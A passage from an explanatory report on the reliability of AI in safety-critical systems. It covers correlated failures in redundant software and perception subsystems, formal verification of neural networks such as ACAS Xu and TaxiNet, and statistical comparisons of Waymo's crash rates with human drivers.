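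of the inputs. At one input a second, that is one failure in about 93 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a single version meets its own rate takes three million inputs without a failure, or 35 days. Testing the voting system directly would take about 32,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider this calculation reasonable for hardware that wears out, because parts with separate housings and power supplies are unlikely to fail at the same moment. Software faults, however, are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and if two teams make the same mistake, both programs fail on the same inputs.

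Without independence, the probability that the vote fails is

P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − 2 P(all three),

where P(1 and 2) is the probability that versions 1 and 2 fail on the same input. Engineers can no longer replace these joint probabilities with products of single ones, so they have to measure them. None of them can exceed the failure probability of the whole system. If the system has to fail less than once in a billion hours, so does each pair, and testing a pair to that level takes as long as testing the system.

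No feasible test can confirm that redundant versions fail independently when joint failures are very rare, although a test can refute it. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true joint rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of producing even one joint failure. Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would then underestimate the failure rate a thousandfold.

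A majority vote among three versions can fail on more inputs than any single version does. If versions 1 and 2 fail on one input, versions 2 and 3 on another, and versions 1 and 3 on a third, each version fails on two inputs but the vote fails on all three.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

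The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the excess was about 100 standard deviations.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some were shared by programs from both universities. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they studied one small program, and that their result does not mean that multiple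 versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

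Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the failures had been independent, the average for three would have been about 0.3. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Combining different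 models therefore works better than combining copies of one model, but nobody can calculate the advantage from the models' separate error rates.

### Testing perception subsystems separately

Mobileye's researchers proposed a similar scheme for driverless cars in 2017. They wanted fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would build three perception subsystems on different technologies, test each one separately, and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. They do not require full independence. They assume only that, for any two subsystems,

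P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where *c* is a modest number. If each subsystem misses a danger with a probability of at most *p*, and reports a phantom danger with a probability of at most *p*, the majority makes one of these errors with a probability of at most 6*cp*². With *c* = 1 and one error of each kind in 100,000 hours, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. The researchers conclude that they need on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

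The saving depends entirely on *c*. Suppose that whenever one subsystem misses a danger, a second has a 1% chance of missing it too. Then *c* is 1,000, and the limit rises to 600 times the target. Engineers would find it hard to rule out even a 1% overlap, because they would have to collect hundreds of failures of one subsystem, and each takes about 100,000 hours to find.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption with physical arguments but give no measurements. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar may report objects that are not there. They add that in such conditions the affected subsystem would report many dangers and make the car drive slowly.

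These arguments make identical errors less likely, but shared conditions can still cause joint failures. Suppose two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only in dense fog, which makes up 1% of the hours. In fog, each fails once in 1,000 hours. Even if their errors in fog are unrelated, both fail in one foggy hour out of a million, or once in 100 million hours overall. Multiplying their overall failure rates, as if the failures were independent, gives once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can correct for fog by testing in it separately, but they cannot do this for a condition they have not thought of.

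### What a small correlation costs

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much labelled data such tests would need. In its most favourable case, a car has to be ten times as safe as a human driver on German roads, perception may cause half of the permitted fatal accidents, and one image every ten metres is enough.

| Perception system | Kilometres | Labelled images |
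|---|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 15 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 522,000 | 52 million |
| Two subsystems with an error correlation of 0.01 | 369 million | 37 billion |

Labelling the images for the direct test would cost more than a trillion euros. Two independent subsystems would make the test feasible, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would remove most of the saving.

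A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the subsystems always fail together. If each fails with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, both fail with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

When failures are rare, the correlation *ρ* is roughly the chance that the second subsystem fails when the first does. Butler and Finelli's misleading century of testing corresponds to a *ρ* of 0.01.

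The same correlation hardly matters when errors are frequent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of two detectors, using different cameras, that each miss 15% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same vehicle about 2.3% of the time, and a correlation of 0.01 raises this only to 2.4%. Engineers can also check such a figure directly with a few thousand labelled vehicles. Redundancy is therefore easiest to verify when errors are frequent, which is also when engineers least need an alternative to direct testing.

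Engineers cannot shorten the test by measuring the correlation between failures first. In Gottschalk and colleagues' favourable case, each of two independent subsystems is allowed to fail about once in 71,000 kilometres. To show that the second subsystem fails in fewer than one in 71,000 of the first one's failures, engineers have to examine about 212,000 of those failures. Collecting them takes 15 billion kilometres of driving, the same distance as the direct test.

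Engineers could reduce labelling by comparing the subsystems' outputs automatically and examining only the disagreements, but they would overlook any case in which both subsystems miss the same pedestrian. Knight and Leveson raised this objection to a common argument for writing two versions of a program, that testers could treat any matching outputs as correct.

### Correlations between networks and between sensors

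Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between the errors of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters. For two networks, it was 0.71 when they shared training data and 0.58 when they did not. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference. With separate training data, each network was wrong on about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of the letters, but with a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6%.

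On the letters where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. Some of these letters may have had wrong labels, which would count as errors for both networks. The researchers then trained two networks to make different mistakes. The correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy also fell, from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Even that level of correlation would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten. The images were simple and the networks often failed on them, so these figures are not estimates for rare failures on the road. They show, however, that separate training is weak evidence of independence.

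Real sensors differ from each other more than two views of a digit do, but they can still share causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar and radar. Temperature changes, for example, can disturb the calibration of both lidar and radar, and heat or vibration can shift sensors relative to one another. The researchers know of no systematic catalogue of how different faults interact.

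Researchers have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data. Testers can use it to check whether a car still detects a pedestrian when its camera is blurred and its lidar has lost power, but they would need data from cars in service to learn how often the two faults occur together.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that feeding camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel gives overlapping views but no independence. The learned encoder in Waymo's 2025 design fuses all three, so engineers could not validate it by testing three separate subsystems and multiplying their failure rates. Fusion may still make perception more accurate, since a network can use radar to interpret an unclear image.

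### A simpler safeguard

Engineers who use redundant models can claim a joint failure rate only as low as the one they have measured. If a car brakes whenever either of two subsystems reports a danger, it is also guaranteed to miss no more dangers than the better subsystem would alone, but it will brake for the false alarms of both.

Another approach is to add a simpler component that limits what the learned one can do. Suppose a hand-written program blocks any command that would take a car above 45 mph. If the limiter, the speed sensor and the brakes work correctly, the car does not accelerate past 45 mph, whatever the learned planner commands. Engineers don't need statistics about the planner to make this claim, and the limiter may be simple enough for them to prove correct. But the claim covers only speed, and a car can kill somebody at 30 mph.

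Broader limits depend on perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose explicit rules for keeping safe distances and responding to danger, and argue that a car following them would not cause a collision. Their guarantee does not cover sensing mistakes. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the car cannot apply the rule for keeping a safe distance from that pedestrian.

A safeguard against missed objects therefore needs its own way of detecting them. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes a largely rule-based monitor that checks a learned detector against lidar data. The monitor eliminated most of the detector's misses, and the rest were heavily hidden objects that posed no direct danger to the car. But the detector and monitor rely on a single lidar system, so a fault in that sensor could make both fail. The Volvo emergency brake that Uber switched off in its test car was a more independent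 backup because it had its own radar.

A safeguard is simplest when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turn red if two programs disagree, and an Airbus A310 wing-flap control system that disconnects when the outputs of its two programs differ by too much. Neither system has to determine which program is right, but both remain vulnerable to an error that the two programs share.

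Engineers can also combine a measured failure rate with confidence that a safeguard has no faults at all. Suppose tests show that a planner gives a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours, and assessors are 99% sure that the safeguard blocks every such command. Even if a faulty safeguard would block none of them, the expected rate of unblocked commands is at most

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

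This calculation does not assume that the planner and the safeguard fail independently, because it allows for a faulty safeguard that fails whenever the planner does. But the result is an average over two possibilities. The assessors believe there is a 99% chance that no dangerous command gets through and a 1% chance that every car in the fleet lets one through as often as once in 10,000 hours.

The 99% has to come mainly from analysing the safeguard, which is realistic only if the safeguard is simple. But this evidence can remain valid after engineers retrain the planner, because a safeguard that blocks every dangerous command will still do so.

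## Can formal verification prove what testing cannot?

A test shows what a network does with one input, while formal verification is an attempt to prove a property of every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody would think to test. If engineers could prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, they would not have to drive millions of miles to estimate how often it misses one. Nobody can prove that today, but researchers have proved narrower claims about networks, simplified models of whole systems, and rules that limit what a car may do.

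### What a proof covers

Engineers first specify a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs. For a network *f*, a verifier then tries to prove that

*f*(*x*) is outside *S* for every *x* in *X*,

which is the definition that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives. If the claim is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in *X* with an unsafe output.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute

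*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),

and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 3. They could try a million inputs and still miss the worst one.

Interval bounds cover all the inputs at once. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of *h*₂, so the output lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first neuron reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, but the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same *x*₂.

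The remedy is to split the inputs into two cases. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is at most 1 and the output is at most 3. If *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is at most 1 and the output is again at most 3. Together the cases cover every input, so the claim is proved. (The true maximum is 2, and more splitting would bring the bound closer to it.)

This example adapts one from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). An incomplete verifier calculates bounds and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with network size. Verification is NP-complete for networks built from neurons like these, so probably no method is fast for every network.

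### From one network to two aircraft

Researchers have tried many of these methods on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For an early prototype, developers compressed a huge table of advice into 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. One required property is that the networks advise a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

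The first verifiers took between seconds and days for each such property, and sometimes never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

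These properties concern a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice. Each piece also determines which network the system uses next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and the protected aircraft follows all advice immediately.

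They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of cases to run through the networks. Their program started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. It then worked backwards, second by second, to check whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart.

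It usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the near-collisions also happened when the researchers replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the faster aircraft's path. The problem had not shown up in proofs about single pieces of advice because no turn causes the near-collision on its own.

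When Bak and Tran considered only protected aircraft flying at 682 to 818 mph, they proved that the rounded system allows no near-collision. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the system with rounding, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. At 657 mph, the original system had a near-collision while the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.

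Random simulation would have been unlikely to find that case. In 150 million random encounters of this type, only about seven ended in a near-collision, and the protected aircraft was flying no faster than 234 mph in any of them. But the backward search, like other searches for failures, does not give a failure rate.

Incomplete methods can give engineers a less useful answer. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a 12-day computation that proved ACAS Xu safe for 90.3% of the starting states studied. The remaining 9.7% could have been dangerous or merely hard to analyse. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) fully verified two simpler systems, VerticalCAS (the system in the coverage studies) and its horizontal counterpart.

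### Why cameras are harder

The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few physical quantities, so engineers can express "another aircraft is directly ahead" as ranges of distance and angle. A camera image has perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian.

Researchers usually settle for proving local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one photograph, say of a pedestrian, stays the same if every pixel changes by up to a small amount, such as 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A proof rules out errors from slight noise in that photograph. It does not cover the same pedestrian one step further to the left, because that movement changes many pixels by much more. A thousand such proofs are therefore like a thousand tests with a small margin around each.

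Engineers can cover more varied images with a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture. They can connect its output to the perception network's input, so the combined network has only a few inputs, whose ranges they can specify.

One task in the 2026 competition used a network that generated the view from a car, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that controlled the surroundings. A second network estimated the distance from the image. The verifiers had to decide whether the estimate always stayed within a set margin of the distance given to the first network. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 cases, proving eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

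Researchers have also applied the idea to TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues generated images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing everything else that varies between images. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. By 2026, nine tools could settle all 60 cases in a competition task based on the same network, which combines the image generator and the controller. However, that task only compares the network with a simpler approximation of it.

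The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot represent every shadow, puddle and tyre mark, and if the generator never produces a puddle, the proof does not cover images with puddles. Katz and colleagues measured how well their generator covered plausible images, but that measurement also depends on a sample.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

The table shows how many cases the overall winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled in several tasks.

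| Network | Parameters | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, while the much smaller transformers use operations that are harder to bound. The percentages are not comparable either, because the transformer task excludes the easy cases.

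*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main tasks. The 2026 competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main tasks. Its runner-up was a program that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The program settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main cases, 56 fewer than the winner.

Verifiers can have bugs too. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. The organisers could have penalised a false proof only if another tool had found a counterexample. They did penalise ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers in other tasks. In the long term, they want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

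Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to analyse a network with one very wide layer. They halved this by dividing the work between two graphics processors, but for deeper networks this made the bounds much looser. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. This is much less than a proof about the model's answers.

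Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list state-of-the-art results for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. One network classified 84% of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66% of the test pictures that the network would still be correct if each pixel changed by up to two brightness steps. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps classified 57% correctly, and a verifier could prove that it would withstand those changes for 35%.

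### Proofs about probabilities

Engineers can avoid analysing the images by replacing the camera and the network with a table of error frequencies. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They counted how often the network mistook each position for another in a representative set of images. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, with confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images.

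A table of error frequencies does not show whether errors come in runs, which mattered a great deal for the pedestrian detector. If three wrong reports in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong, the risk is eight in a million when the errors are independent, but up to 2% when one tyre mark causes all three.

Proma and colleagues did a similar calculation for a warehouse robot. They described each situation by whether the robot is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. This gave 16 situations. They kept 12 of these, assuming that an obstacle in a doorway had never come up in testing. For each situation, they listed the probability of each possible next step. When nothing is nearby, for example, there is an 85% chance that nothing changes, a 5% chance that another robot appears and a 1% chance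 of failure. A model like this, in which the next step depends only on the current situation, is called a Markov chain.

The researchers then wrote their safety requirements in a formal logic and used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of a given event in such a model. The probability of failure within nine steps was 20% if the robot started with nothing nearby and 44% if it started with only another robot present. Oddly, the probability was lowest, at 11%, if it started with an obstacle, a person and another robot all present. The robot may be more cautious in that situation, or the estimates may be poor.

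Proma and colleagues give neither the number of tests nor confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell. To see how much this matters, take a robot that stays in one situation and fails with a probability of 1% per step. Within nine steps it fails with probability

1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%.

If the 1% comes from one failure in 100 test steps, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, and the nine-step figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 40%. With 100 failures in 10,000 steps, the nine-step figure narrows to between 7% and 10%. The model checker's arithmetic is exact in both cases, but only more testing can reduce the uncertainty. For a robot that must fail less than once in a million steps, the engineers would again need about three million test steps without a failure.

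### A rule for driving decisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove something about a driving rule instead of a network. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns common-sense principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematical conditions. For a car following another vehicle in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

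or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead and *t* the car's response time. The car may accelerate by up to *a* during that time and must then brake by at least *b*. The hardest braking it expects from the vehicle ahead is *B*.

The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead needs. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), *t* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

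If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the car has to respond within these limits until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the car never hits the vehicle ahead is by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the required response to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. If there are several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

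As with a simpler safeguard, the proof still holds after engineers retrain the planner, as long as the car always enforces the rule. But it depends on the values in the formula. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner, and a car that does only the minimum the rule requires hits it at 14 mph. Assuming the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would increase the safe distance to 65 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that driving this defensively would disrupt normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, which may differ for wet or icy roads.

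The rule also depends on correct measurements. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and the car measures its speed as 20, the car keeps a distance of 40 metres when it needs 51. The researchers rely on redundant perception to make sensing errors rare enough, so the problem of correlated failures applies here too.

Even with perfect perception, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a collision. A car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot avoid a collision if the driver in the next lane swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules, but a driverless car has to share the road with people who don't.

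## What do hundreds of millions of driverless miles show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's record does not meet that test, because it includes deaths and Waymo kept changing the software. It does give good evidence about injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

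### Three serious crashes

Waymo publishes its crash record online in its Safety Impact Data Hub and compares it with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. In the latest release, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, 95% fewer than the benchmark of 0.21. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object made contact with one of its moving or waiting cars, whoever was at fault.

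The rounded rates don't show how few serious crashes there were. Waymo gives the exact reduction as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 55 / 0.9482 = 58 serious crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three.

Three crashes are few enough for chance to matter. By the formula for tests that allow some failures, a fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over the same distance would still have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. A similar calculation for three or more crashes gives a lower limit of 0.6 for the average. With 95% confidence, Waymo's true rate is between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. That is 85% to 99% below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right.

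The same method recovers the approximate counts for each city. The last column gives the chance that cars crashing at the human rate would have had so few crashes.

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Under 0.0001% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
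| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo lists Atlanta as having 100% fewer serious crashes, but a fleet of average human drivers could easily have had none there either.

Two earlier releases also imply three serious crashes. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June it reported 94% fewer over 220 million. Waymo therefore apparently had no new serious crashes in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 21.

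That may be too favourable. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report says so, and leaves the classification open until it has obtained the report. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A motorcyclist had died in nearby Tempe the year before. Waymo's count for Phoenix is one, so it leaves out at least one of these crashes. Counting one more crash, for an overall total of four, would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

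### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and keep only passenger vehicles.

They then count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the second rate is the fair comparison. Police-reported crashes in the US involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so using the first rate for human drivers would make Waymo look 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

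The next adjustment is for location. In an imaginary city, human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. Waymo reweights the human rates this way, area by area. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

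Finally, Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This correction increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 74% to 82%. The share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments because it has no reliable estimate of how many go unreported.

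The serious-injury result does not depend much on these choices. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, three crashes would still be 90% fewer than expected.

### The Insurance Institute's study

Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, including some that an ordinary driver would not have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed those incidents from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police.

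For Waymo cars without a driver, the answer was yes in 25 cases, maybe in 39 and no in 308. The researchers counted each maybe as a yes, which gave 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

These judgements affect the size of the reduction, which would have risen to 88% if the researchers had counted only the 25 clear cases. But Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents.

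| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate in Austin 4% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

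In San Francisco, chance alone leaves a range of 4% to 58% fewer crashes, and the human crash figure used for comparison also looks too low. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The injury data support this: 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes were missing from Californian police files. Waymo (2025) also cited inconsistent reporting when it removed its comparison of police-reported crashes from the hub, though the numbers remained available for download. For injury crashes, San Francisco's result is close to those of the other cities.

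Geography probably also helps explain why the two human benchmarks differ. The Institute's rate, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, covers the whole urban area around San Francisco and gives no extra weight to the dense streets where robotaxis spend much of their time. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of 1.5. This gap is a reason for caution about Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the reduction is still 76% against the Institute's much lower benchmark.

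Across all cities, the two methods give surprisingly similar reductions in injuries, 81% in the Institute's study and 82% on Waymo's hub. Waymo's figures for both its own cars and human drivers are roughly two and a half times as high as the Institute's, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Both methods rely on Waymo's mileage, but the company would have to have overstated it about threefold to erase the 68% reduction.

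### Objections to the comparison

Human drivers are an easy standard, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study of 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars. This partly answers the objection, because recent cars have better safety equipment than the average car, but their drivers can still be drunk.

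Of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's crashes, 31 were empty and so had no passengers to injure. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only damage, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down, by 82%.

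Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and replaced no human driving, one could count injury crashes against only the other half, which would lower the reduction from 82% to 64%. This calculation is harsh on Waymo, because human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers.

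Quartz (2026) reports that critics also object that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, that there are too few severe crashes, and that much of the data comes from the company. The restriction to mapped urban roads limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison unfair, since the human benchmark covers similar roads. The interval already allows for there being only three serious crashes. The Institute's study only partly answers the objection about company data, because it relies on Waymo's mileage.

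Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Crash statistics miss failures that don't end in a crash, such as the school-bus violations behind the December 2025 recall. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, add in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

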